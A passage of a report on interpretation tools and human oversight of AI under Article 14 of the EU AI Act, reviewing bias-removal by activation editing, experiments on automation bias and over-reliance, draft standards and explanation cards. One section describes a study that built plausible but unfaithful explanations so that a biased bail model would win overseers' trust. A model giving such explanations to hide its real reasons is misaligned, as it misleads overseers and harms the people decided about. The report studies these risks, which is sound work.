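If the text leaves out the influence of a name, the model's internal calculations may still show it. While a model processes a CV, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people, and for texts about men and women, in a set of invented decisions. The difference between two averages gives a direction in the activations that corresponds to race or gender. They then removed the applicant's position along this direction:

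$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u \rangle - b\bigr)\,u$$

Here v is the activation, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 3 and 1, b is 2. Applicants at 3.4 and 0.8 both move to 2, so the model now processes them identically in this respect.

On four open models, the edit reduced the bias to less than 2.5 per cent in every test and usually to less than 1 per cent. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

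Karvonen and Marks used the method to correct models and did not test it with recruiters. It could serve as an interpretation tool if the software ranked all applicants with and without the edit and marked those whose rank changed. It would be misleading to show only that the activations contain information about race, because a model can represent a fact without using it in the ranking. It is unknown whether recruiters would make better decisions with such a warning. Providers who buy access to a closed model usually cannot offer this warning, because they do not have the activations.

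### How people respond to written reasons

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. With links to sources, people relied more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, though Kim and colleagues expect that broken or worthless links would not help. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

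*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. But a recruiter normally sees one ranking from one run, and so cannot notice that another run would have ranked applicants differently. A provider could run the model ten times and display each applicant's range, such as "ranked between 4th and 11th". This would also show which applicants the system cannot really tell apart, a point that Punzi and colleagues raise in their questions. It would not reveal a bias that lowers the same applicants' rank in every run.

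Later work on fact-checking had more favourable results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who saw explanations did not over-rely on the AI more than people who saw none. Participants' comments suggest they often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more. The study does not show which came first, so sceptical people may look for evidence, and providing it may do little for the others.

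In the LSAT experiment, people who saw explanations from a language model answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5 per cent for those who saw explanations by experts. They agreed with the AI more often when it was right and answered correctly more often when it was wrong. A logic question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader who follows the steps can find a mistake. An argument about a job applicant is less strict. For example, "little evidence of leading a team" may be true of an applicant but still be a poor reason to rank them ninth.

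The wording of a written reason may influence recruiters, and a provider can test this before release. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) had a language model explain its predictions in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The study measured how often people were right, how often they followed the predictions and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A provider could repeat this with recruiters and rankings that contain deliberate mistakes. If more persuasive wording leads recruiters to accept more mistakes, the provider should choose plainer wording, even if recruiters like it less.

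### Checking the reasons against the CV

A recruiter can check written reasons without access to the model. If one reason is that an applicant has never led a team, but the CV mentions eight years as a shift supervisor, the model has made a mistake and the recruiter should move the applicant up. Heat maps and SHAP charts rarely expose a factual error so directly. The software can make the check faster by showing the CV line on which each statement is based, which would be equivalent to the sources in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

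However, this check shows only whether the reasons are true of the applicant. In the example with the two names, the reasons would pass the check both times. Nearly every CV has strengths and weaknesses, so a model can produce true reasons for almost any rank.

Comparing applicants is a stronger check. If the applicant in ninth place lost points for "little evidence of leading a team", the recruiter can see whether those in second and third place have led one. If they have not, the reason cannot fully explain the ranking, and the recruiter should ask what else separates the applicants. It may be other experience, or it may be nothing relevant. The software could help by listing every applicant to whom the same criticism applies. Comparing applicants requires no information about how the model works, so it is also possible with a closed model.

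A company that sends the written reasons to rejected applicants takes an additional risk. If its recruiters simply adopt the ranking, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling may apply. The ruling requires a faithful explanation, and reasons that the model generated to fit an applicant's ninth place in the ranking would not meet that requirement.

The heading above the text can prevent some of the misreading. "Why this applicant ranked ninth" is a claim about the model, which a provider can support only with tests such as changing the name or adding team leadership to the CV. If the heading is instead "How this CV compares with the job requirements", the claims are about the applicant, and the recruiter can check them against the CV in a minute.

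## Experiments on explanations and misplaced trust

Explanations can be plausible without being faithful, as the previous sections showed. Critics of interpretation tools fear that a plausible explanation may persuade readers who cannot tell the difference to accept wrong outputs that they would have questioned without it. Whether this happens depends on how people react, so a provider cannot find out by examining the model. Researchers have tested it in experiments, mostly online, with tasks such as pricing apartments or judging reviews.

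### Trust in a bail model that uses race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built an explanation to win trust for a bad model. The model predicts whether a defendant whom an American judge releases on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then trained the model to use race and gender and ignore the other two facts.

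They also generated three sets of simple rules to explain the model. Each set gave the same prediction as the model in more than 97 per cent of cases but used different facts. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
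|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and court record only, of the four | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 9 and 88 per cent. The students had also received a clear warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

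Rudin's warning that an explanation can match a model's predictions while citing different facts applies whenever those facts reveal the ones it leaves out. Suppose a credit model refuses everyone born abroad, and in the bank's records these are exactly the people without a domestic credit history. The rule "refuse anyone without a domestic credit history" then always gives the right prediction, but it is not the model's rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an acceptable-looking explanation of this kind exists whenever

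$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+$$

Here L(E,B) is how often the best possible explanation disagrees with the model, $\epsilon_R$ is how often the best model without the objectionable facts disagrees with the real one, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement from limiting the explanation to acceptable facts. The reader tolerates disagreement up to $\epsilon_+$. If the three errors are 1, 1 and 0.5 per cent, the sum is 3.5 per cent, and a reader who tolerates 4 per cent would accept the misleading explanation. A provider's report that its explanations agree with the model 98 per cent of the time therefore gives little information about the model's reasons.

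This is strong evidence that readers can fail to notice an unfaithful explanation, but Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, which an honest provider would not do. Explanations can also mislead by accident. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) use "fairwashing" to describe explanation tools wrongly suggesting that a model is unbiased, and attribute it partly to the tools' limited ability to detect bias.

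The students could not have noticed the problem from the rules alone. Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. The group is very small, but the result suggests that readers do better when they can ask about the facts that worry them.

Technical training does not prevent misreadings. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two common interpretation tools, including SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. If people who build models misread these charts, a loan officer with a day's training probably will too.

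### Accepting right and wrong advice

An overseer has to avoid accepting particular wrong outputs, which is different from trusting a model in general. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured this acceptance of wrong outputs in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noted that earlier experiments gave people an AI that was much more accurate than they were. In one, people predicted income categories correctly 65 per cent of the time alone and 73 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was correct 75 per cent of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI improves their results, so an explanation that merely persuades them appears to help.

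Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive, or to answer LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, and for LSAT questions it was a short written argument. Each version had about 100 participants. Those who judged reviews received a bonus for high accuracy, which they could not earn by always following the AI.

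On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose on the questions the AI got right and fell on those it got wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 84 of 100 cases, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by 1 percentage point in those cases and lowers it by 5 points in the other 16. People would gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.80, so overall accuracy would barely change. A provider that tested only overall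 accuracy would report that its explanations do no harm, even though overseers would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and 30 per cent said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent for the LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing obvious mistakes. Explanations therefore seem to increase the acceptance of wrong outputs mainly where readers cannot easily see the mistake.

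Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce blind agreement. When the AI's confidence was low, their software also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with uncertain answers less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because people who doubted an answer did not always know the right one. Replacing the AI's highlights with passages chosen by a researcher did not help either, although participants liked them better. For the beer reviews, 70 per cent rated the AI's assistance useful with these highlights, compared with 57 per cent for confidence alone. A provider relying on a customer survey would have chosen a display that did not improve decisions.

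A more recent experiment had more encouraging results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured *appropriate reliance*, the share of cases in which people follow right advice or override wrong advice. It reports that written explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the advice came in separate parts. The paper cautions that this does not show that people could tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is right most of the time, people who accept its advice more readily will also score higher. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, so the experiment does not confirm the harm that Bansal and colleagues found.

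### Seeing exactly how the model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether misplaced trust persists when the explanation is completely faithful. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw the complete formula, which in its simplest version added 1,000 dollars for each square foot and 350,000 dollars for each bathroom to a fixed amount. This explanation was completely faithful because the formula was the model itself.

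In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. The last two were unusual. One, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction for it was much too high because the formula added the full amount for each extra bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Anyone who looked at the formula could see this.

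People who saw the simple formula were best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than those who saw only the prediction. On ordinary apartments, people with the simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a more complicated model. A second experiment with 750 people and prices ten times lower gave much the same results.

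Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, some saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model more, and with it, those who saw the formula did about as well as those who did not. Without the message, people who saw the formula again did worse.

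This result complicates Rudin's argument for interpretable models in credit scoring. A scorecard can help a bank find faults before it uses the model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their model's formula to work out which apartments would expose its mistake. But a loan officer with forty files to process may read the points on the scorecard instead of the file. The provider could have the software flag unusual files and hide the model's details until the officer asks for them.

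The experiment also shows that the critics' argument is incomplete, because even a faithful explanation can cause over-reliance if it draws attention away from the case. Testing whether a tool is faithful is therefore not enough to show that it helps the overseer.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Several results suggest that explanations can reduce misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and accept the answer if checking takes too much effort. In their five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. In a large maze, checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is easier than finding the way out. When the maze was easy, an explanation saved little effort and made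 little difference.

Fok and Weld argue from such results that, in general, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer, and that showing the model's reasoning does not help in itself. Weld also co-authored the study that used reviews and LSAT questions, in which highlighted words often showed why an answer was plausible without making it much easier to check.

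The rule may explain why two experiments with LSAT questions disagree. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but language-model explanations in the previous section's experiment helped people even then. Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for every wrong option, matching the tone and length of the arguments for the right ones. These arguments were at most two sentences long, so readers had little to check. A language model that argues for a wrong answer at greater length may leave a gap that a careful reader can find. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

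A path through a maze is either correct or not, but no explanation can prove that a family needs aid or that an applicant would be a good manager. An overseer can usually verify only one input to the decision. If the software says that a family's income is above the limit and displays the payslip, the official can check the income in seconds. A chart showing that income raised the score by 12 points gives the official nothing comparable to check.

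Even then, as with written reasons about a CV, a correct statement does not show what produced the output. Tools that link each statement to the file are therefore most useful where the law sets the criteria and the official can check them all.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* contrasts explaining the system with another remedy for over-reliance, making people consider the evidence themselves. Researchers call designs that do this *cognitive forcing*. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people. One required a decision before the AI's advice appeared, another showed the advice only on request, and the third made people wait for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced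 it most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

The third apartment experiment supports asking people for their own decision before showing them the model's. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned about the model. When they saw the model's predictions and could revise their own, those who saw the formula were as good at correcting the inflated prices as those who did not. The experiment did not randomly assign people to price the apartments before or after seeing the model's predictions, so the comparison with the earlier experiments is weaker than a direct test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who made their own estimate first were more likely to notice the odd combination of rooms.

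The experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model, using a quantity called *weight of advice*:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who first says 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1.2 million and settles on 1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. Someone who adopts the prediction has a weight of 1. The average weight was about the same for people who saw the simple formula and people who saw only a more complicated model's predictions, so seeing how the model worked did not make its advice more influential.

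A person's first decision is independent of a model only if they have not learned to imitate it. In a pilot, people estimated the price of each apartment and then saw the model's prediction for it. Those who saw the simple formula soon made first estimates closer to predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned how much a bathroom adds to the predicted price. An official who has used the same system for a year could likewise decide first and still reproduce its mistakes. A benefits authority could guard against this by having officials decide some cases without the system.

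Deciding first also takes time, and saving time is usually a reason for buying the software. Bansal and colleagues describe a tension between speed, accuracy and independence. They suggest other designs, such as an AI that presents the best evidence for each option without recommending one, or one that gives an explanation only when its answer differs from the person's. An authority could also ask staff to decide first only in unusual or serious cases, which would preserve most of the time saved.

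### From online tasks to caseworkers

The largest overview is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than a hundred experimental studies of AI advice in general, not explanations in particular. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost accuracy on decisions but gained on tasks that involved creating something. They also did worse where the AI was better than people, and better where it was not.

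A person and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two even when the AI's advice helps the person. In the income experiment, people's accuracy rose from 65 to 73 per cent with the AI, but stayed below the AI's own 75. This matters for Article 14 because a human check can lower overall accuracy when the system is good. That is no reason to drop the check, since its purpose includes protecting people's rights, and a few serious mistakes can matter more than many small ones.

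It is uncertain how far the online results apply to a caseworker. People in the study by Bansal and colleagues spent about 17 seconds on each review, learned immediately whether they were right, and earned five cents for each correct answer. A benefits official has more time and experience, can phone the family, and may have to defend the decision in court. These differences should help the official catch mistakes. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise to experts in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis.

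Other differences make over-reliance more likely at work than in the experiments. The readers of book reviews learned the right answers, but the official, like a hospital nurse, may never learn them and so cannot find out when to distrust the system. Errors may also be rarer at work, which makes people less alert. Heavy workloads and fatigue add to this, whereas the experiments with reviews and exam questions took about 15 minutes.

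The limited evidence from professionals suggests that expertise does not solve the problem of misplaced trust. In the largest trial with hospital clinicians, described in the section on heat maps, explanations did not significantly reduce the damage that biased advice did to their diagnoses. The students who trusted the misleading bail explanation knew at least something about bail decisions. Studies have also found automation bias in personnel selection and public administration. There seems to be no trial in which caseworkers decide realistic files, some with wrong AI proposals, with and without explanations. Until someone runs one, providers can take the direction of the online results as a warning, but they can't assume the effects would be the same size in practice.

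### Points (b) and (c) of Article 14(4)

Point (b) of Article 14(4) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, this seems to be the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history hardly explains why the Act names no others. They fear that providers will read the rule as requiring only a notice in the manual. Since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue that providers must take measures that actually make the bias less likely.

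If they are right, points (b) and (c) can conflict. Suppose a benefits system makes 50 wrong proposals among 1,000. Officials catch 30 when they see only the proposal, and 25 when the software adds a chart of reasons. The provider can say it offered the chart under point (c) to help officials interpret the output. But the chart has increased the bias that point (b) addresses, and five more families receive the wrong decision.

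An overseer can interpret an output correctly and still rely on it too much. In the apartment experiments, the people who saw the simple formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they were worse at correcting its mistake than people who saw no formula. The conflict therefore cannot be dismissed by assuming that officials who accept a wrong proposal have misinterpreted it, and that the chart thus fails under point (c) as well.

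Article 14(4)(c) prescribes no particular tool, so a provider that finds its explanatory chart increases over-reliance should be free to leave it out, and arguably must, because Article 14(1) requires effective oversight. Leaving it out is harder if the overseer has nothing else to judge the case by. The provider then has to change how the tool works, for example by showing it only after the overseer has made a first decision, linking it to documents the overseer can check, or letting the overseer rerun the model with a corrected fact.

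A notice about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent misplaced trust. The law students read a general warning about the explanations, and most of those who saw the misleading rules still trusted the model. The red message about an unusual apartment worked better, perhaps because it concerned the case at hand and pointed to something to check. The experiments did not compare the two kinds of warning directly, and people may stop noticing red messages if they see them on every tenth file. Still, providers have more reason to invest in specific warnings than in a paragraph in the manual about automation bias.

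Measures against automation bias may also lead overseers to reject too many correct outputs, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out. In the apartment experiment, people would have done better on ordinary apartments by adopting the model's prediction than by adjusting it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this reduces wrongful rejections without an equal rise in over-reliance. This would use the persuasive effect of explanations where it does least harm, but the software has to estimate trust correctly, and a person may have good reason to distrust the answer.

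The provider controls only some of the causes of over-reliance. It designs the display and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, the training and the time for each case. The Act places the duty in point (b) on the provider alone, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue from Article 26(2) that deployers share it to the extent that they control the causes. This seems right for measures such as having reviewers decide before they see the AI output. The provider can build that step into the software, but it achieves little if the deployer allows only two minutes for each file.

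Other critics doubt that rules about human involvement achieve much. According to a post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal debate, EU technology law risks creating the appearance of oversight without the substance. Wilson and colleagues cite Green, who thinks such policies let public bodies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. The experiments support these doubts about untested human checks, but they do not show that every check fails. People corrected the apartment model more when the software pointed out what was odd.

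The provisions are also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single wrong decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it. To prove the bias, an authority would need many decisions or an expensive re-enactment of the oversight process. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical evidence, for example from a psychologist who examines the training materials and the times at which overseers made their decisions. Wrong outputs are also difficult to identify where the decision involves judgement. In their example, a provider promises that its recruitment system will select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent, but people may still disagree about whether the selection was unfair. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers making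 judges the overseers of systems that support their own decisions. Judges are even harder to assess, because no standard outside the legal procedure determines whether a judgment is correct.

Asking officials to decide first could make the evidence easier to collect. If the software stores the official's own amount, the proposal and the final amount, an authority can calculate the weight of advice over thousands of cases. An official who almost always adopts the proposal, even after first reaching a very different amount, may be relying on the system too much or may be right to defer to it. To find out, the authority has to review a sample of the files in which the official switched to the proposal.

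## Draft standards and proposed tests for interpretation tools

Before selling a system, a provider has little guidance on whether its chart or heat map satisfies Article 14(4)(c). EU product law usually leaves such questions to technical standards.

### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft on quality management for AI providers, defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonisation law. Under Article 40(1) of the Act, authorities must presume that a system conforming to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may instead show compliance in another way.

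The presumption of conformity begins only when the Official Journal lists the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC first publish the standard, and the Commission then checks whether it accurately reflects the Act.

A weak harmonised standard could leave overseers worse off than no standard. If a standard required only a legend beside every credit score, a provider that included one could rely on the presumption of conformity, and an authority would have to prove that bank staff misread the scores anyway. Without the standard, the provider would need its own evidence that staff can read the scores.

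### The draft standard on human oversight

EN 18229-3, a draft standard on human oversight, will matter most for point (c). *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), records an early plan that combined transparency and human oversight in Part 3. An older ISS entry put both in Part 1, together with logging. Transparency now has its own Part 2, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A provider that supplies a SHAP chart will probably need both Part 2 and Part 3, because Article 13 covers the instructions for reading the chart and Article 14 covers oversight by the person reading it.

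In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. One was a small drafting group to complete six of the most delayed texts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The German standards body DIN published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The committee still has to address the comments, so the clauses may change before the final version.

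DIN sells the draft from 105.20 euros but publishes the contents list for free. According to the headings, clause 5.6 covers "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", with one part on support for the people who interpret outputs and another on training material for them. Clause 5.5 covers automation bias and includes a part on testing for it. Clause 6.1 covers the instructions for use, and an annex shows which provisions of the Act each clause is meant to cover.

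It is unclear from the headings whether a provider must test an interpretation tool, or what result would be good enough. Judging by the page numbers, the text is probably short. Clause 5.5 fits on one page, and clause 5.6 starts on that page and ends on the next, whereas the rules on remote biometric identification take about two pages. That leaves little room for a test procedure with numbers of participants and pass marks. The draft also applies to every sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the comment page of the British standards body BSI, so the same clause has to work for heat maps, credit scores and ranked CVs.

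The draft's heading for testing automation bias is a good sign. If clause 5.5.2 requires providers to test overseers with the tool on the screen, the tests would also detect charts that make people accept more wrong outputs. But no heading in clause 5.6 mentions testing, so a provider might be able to satisfy that clause with a display and a training course.

An international standard on human oversight was also in draft in November 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), which describes the standard's content as guidance. Following it would create a presumption of conformity with the Act only if CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard and the Official Journal listed it.

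### Seven items to document for every tool

The preprint *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (March 2025) proposes what a European standard could require of interpretation tools. It argues that the tools are often statistical estimates that can be wrong, so they need quality control before anyone uses them to control the quality of an AI system. A provider that supplies a tool and recommends it for assessing the system would have to give the deployer seven kinds of information. The table applies them to a 95 per cent interval around an essay mark and to a heat map for pneumonia.

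| Information | Interval around an essay mark | Heat map for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show the teacher which marks to check | Help the doctor reject suggestions based on irrelevant parts of the X-ray |
| Exact meaning | For 95% of essays, the examiners' mark lies inside the interval | Covering the red area lowers the score more than covering any other area of that size |
| Argument that the meaning serves the purpose | A wide interval warns of a possibly large error | If the red area is irrelevant to pneumonia, the suggestion is doubtful |
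| Assumptions | New essays resemble the test essays | The model treats a partly covered X-ray normally |
| Measured accuracy | How many intervals contain the examiners' mark, and how many bad marks the teacher finds | Results of covering tests, and how many wrong suggestions doctors reject |
| Instructions | Mark the essay again if the interval is wider than 10 points | What to do if the red area covers a tube or a bone |
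| Failure modes | An unusual essay gets a narrow interval | The doctor takes an uncoloured area for healthy |

The interval is easy to define and check, but the provider needs enough essays. With 100 essays, a correct 95 per cent interval will typically contain the examiners' mark for 91 to 99 of them. With 1,000 essays the range narrows to about 936 to 964, so a result of 930 would be a reason for concern.

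The preprint requires two kinds of accuracy, one for the information itself and one for its usefulness for the stated purpose. Information can have the first without the second. If the marking system is within 12 points of the examiners for exactly 95 per cent of essays, the provider could print "plus or minus 12" beside every mark. The statement would be accurate, but all the intervals would be equally wide, so the teacher could not use them to decide which essays to mark again.

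The heat map runs into a problem earlier in the list. Grad-CAM calculates a weighted sum of learned patterns, which differs from the meaning in the table, so the provider would have to show that the two agree for its own model. Even then, there is little evidence that doctors will reject suggestions when the map marks something irrelevant. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that exposed biased models did not significantly protect clinicians from bad advice. If the provider offers the map only to show where to look, the hit rate and evidence that the map helps doctors find the disease would be enough.

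A SHAP chart could meet the requirement for a definition but not the requirement for an argument. A Shapley value is an exact average, but if the chart is meant to show what would happen without the late payments, no sound argument leads from its 25 points to the correct answer of 40.

The list is useful because filling it in makes a provider notice such gaps, but the list is also incomplete. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider could report a poor result and still meet every item. It describes empirical evidence as results on representative test inputs and doesn't mention overseers, although a tool's usefulness to teachers can hardly be measured without testing it with them. It only recommends including the technical details of the experiments, which an auditor would need to check the reported figures. A provider could also avoid the duty by supplying the chart without recommending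 it for any purpose. A standard should prevent this by treating the display of a tool next to an output as a recommendation.

### What the explanation cards print

Günther and colleagues put some of the same information next to the individual output. The four short paragraphs of their loan card give the refusal and the suggested change, the conditions under which the suggestion stays valid, a warning about facts that could invalidate it, and a description of similar applicants who get the same advice. The earlier example of saving 100 Deutschmarks comes from this card.

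A second card explains a model's prediction that a person has a low income. According to the card, the prediction would change if the person had a master's degree and worked 32 hours a week instead of 25. This also holds for more than 32 hours, but only "as long as your education does not exceed a master's degree". A doctorate could therefore bring back the prediction of a low income. This condition shows an overseer that the model behaves strangely at high levels of education, which the counterfactual alone would not show.

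The software can work out these limits exactly for a decision tree. Suppose a tree refuses everyone aged 30 to 40 with a balance below 8,000 dollars, and approves everyone aged 25 to 35 with a balance between 14,000 and 30,000. An applicant aged 32 with 4,000 dollars is told to add 10,000. To find who else can use this advice, the software subtracts 10,000 from the approved balances, which gives 4,000 to 20,000, and keeps the part that overlaps with the refused group, which is people aged 30 to 35 with 4,000 to 8,000 dollars. Someone with 3,000 dollars would end up with 13,000, which is too low for the approval rule to apply.

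The SHAP card is for a doctor checking a prediction of heart disease. It gives the patient's score, 0.565, and the rule that the model classifies patients with positive scores as sick. It also describes a region of similar patients, which the software builds from the 50 nearest in the data. In the example, the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, among other limits. For each feature, such as age, a plot shows the SHAP values of the patient (a red dot) and of the similar patients (blue dots), with a line through the middle of them.

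Two dotted lines show how far the plot can be trusted as a guide to the effect of age. The software takes each similar patient, changes only the age, and records how the prediction moves. It then shifts the resulting curve so that it passes through that patient's own dot:

$$c_i(z) = f(z, \text{other facts of } i) - f(x_i) + \Phi(x_i)$$

Here $z$ is the new age, $f(x_i)$ is the prediction for patient i, and $\Phi(x_i)$ is the patient's SHAP value for age. The dotted lines are the highest and lowest of these curves at each age. The plot approximately shows the effect of age on the prediction if the dotted lines are close together, but the doctor should not read it that way if they are far apart.

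In the credit model with late payments and high debt, suppose there are four applicants, one for each row of the earlier table, and the one with neither problem is the baseline. The SHAP value for late payments is 10 for the applicant who has only late payments, 25 for the one who has both problems, and 0 for the other two. Late payments would raise the risk of the applicant with only high debt by 40 points, from 10 to 50 per cent, but a loan officer might conclude from the SHAP values that they add only 10 to 25 points. The dotted lines at "late payments" would lie at 10 and 40, so the officer could see that the dots understate the possible effect. In the additive version of the model, where late payments always add 10 points, both lines would lie at 10.

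This improves on a bare chart because the warning comes from rerunning the model, not from the SHAP values. But the paper gives no width at which the lines are too far apart, and the example card says only that the values "roughly reflect how age affects the prediction". The lines also cover only the 50 patients whose data the software used, so another similar patient could fall outside them. When the lines are far apart, the doctor learns only that the plot should be ignored, and has to rely on something else.

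Small deviations can also add up when a model uses many facts. Günther and colleagues prove that if other facts cause a variance of at most ε in each SHAP value, the model differs from an additive one by a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of facts. With ten facts and a typical variation of 1 percentage point in each value, this guarantees only that the typical error is no more than 10 points. The real error may be much smaller, but a provider could not promise a loan officer that from the theorem alone.

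Each card has to be written for one method and one kind of reader, although software can fill in the numbers from a template. Günther and colleagues concede that the SHAP card is more technical than the loan card and hope others will develop simpler ones. A plot with red and blue dots and dotted lines could confuse a doctor as much as the chart it is meant to clarify. Until someone tests the cards on readers, the loan card seems more likely to help because it tells them what to do in plain sentences.

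### Scoring the methods against the Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten post-hoc explanation methods that work with any model. For Articles 13 and 14, SHAP scores highest, at 0.84 out of 1. RuleSHAP, which imitates the model with if-then rules chosen with the help of SHAP values, scores 0.70. Partial dependence plots (PDP), which show how the average prediction changes with one input, score 0.65.

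They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. A lawyer among them also determined how strongly each provision requires each property. The score of a method for one group of properties is a weighted average:

$$w = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s \cdot \text{Score}_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

Score is the rating divided by 5, and λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the average over the groups that the provision requires, which for Articles 13 and 14 are faithfulness and robustness. A method gets no score if it does not fit the provision at all, for example if it describes only the whole model when the law requires an explanation of one decision.

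SHAP's 0.84 can be recalculated from the ratings:

| Property | Weight | SHAP's rating | Rating divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only facts that influenced the output | 0.75 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Leaves out only irrelevant facts | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
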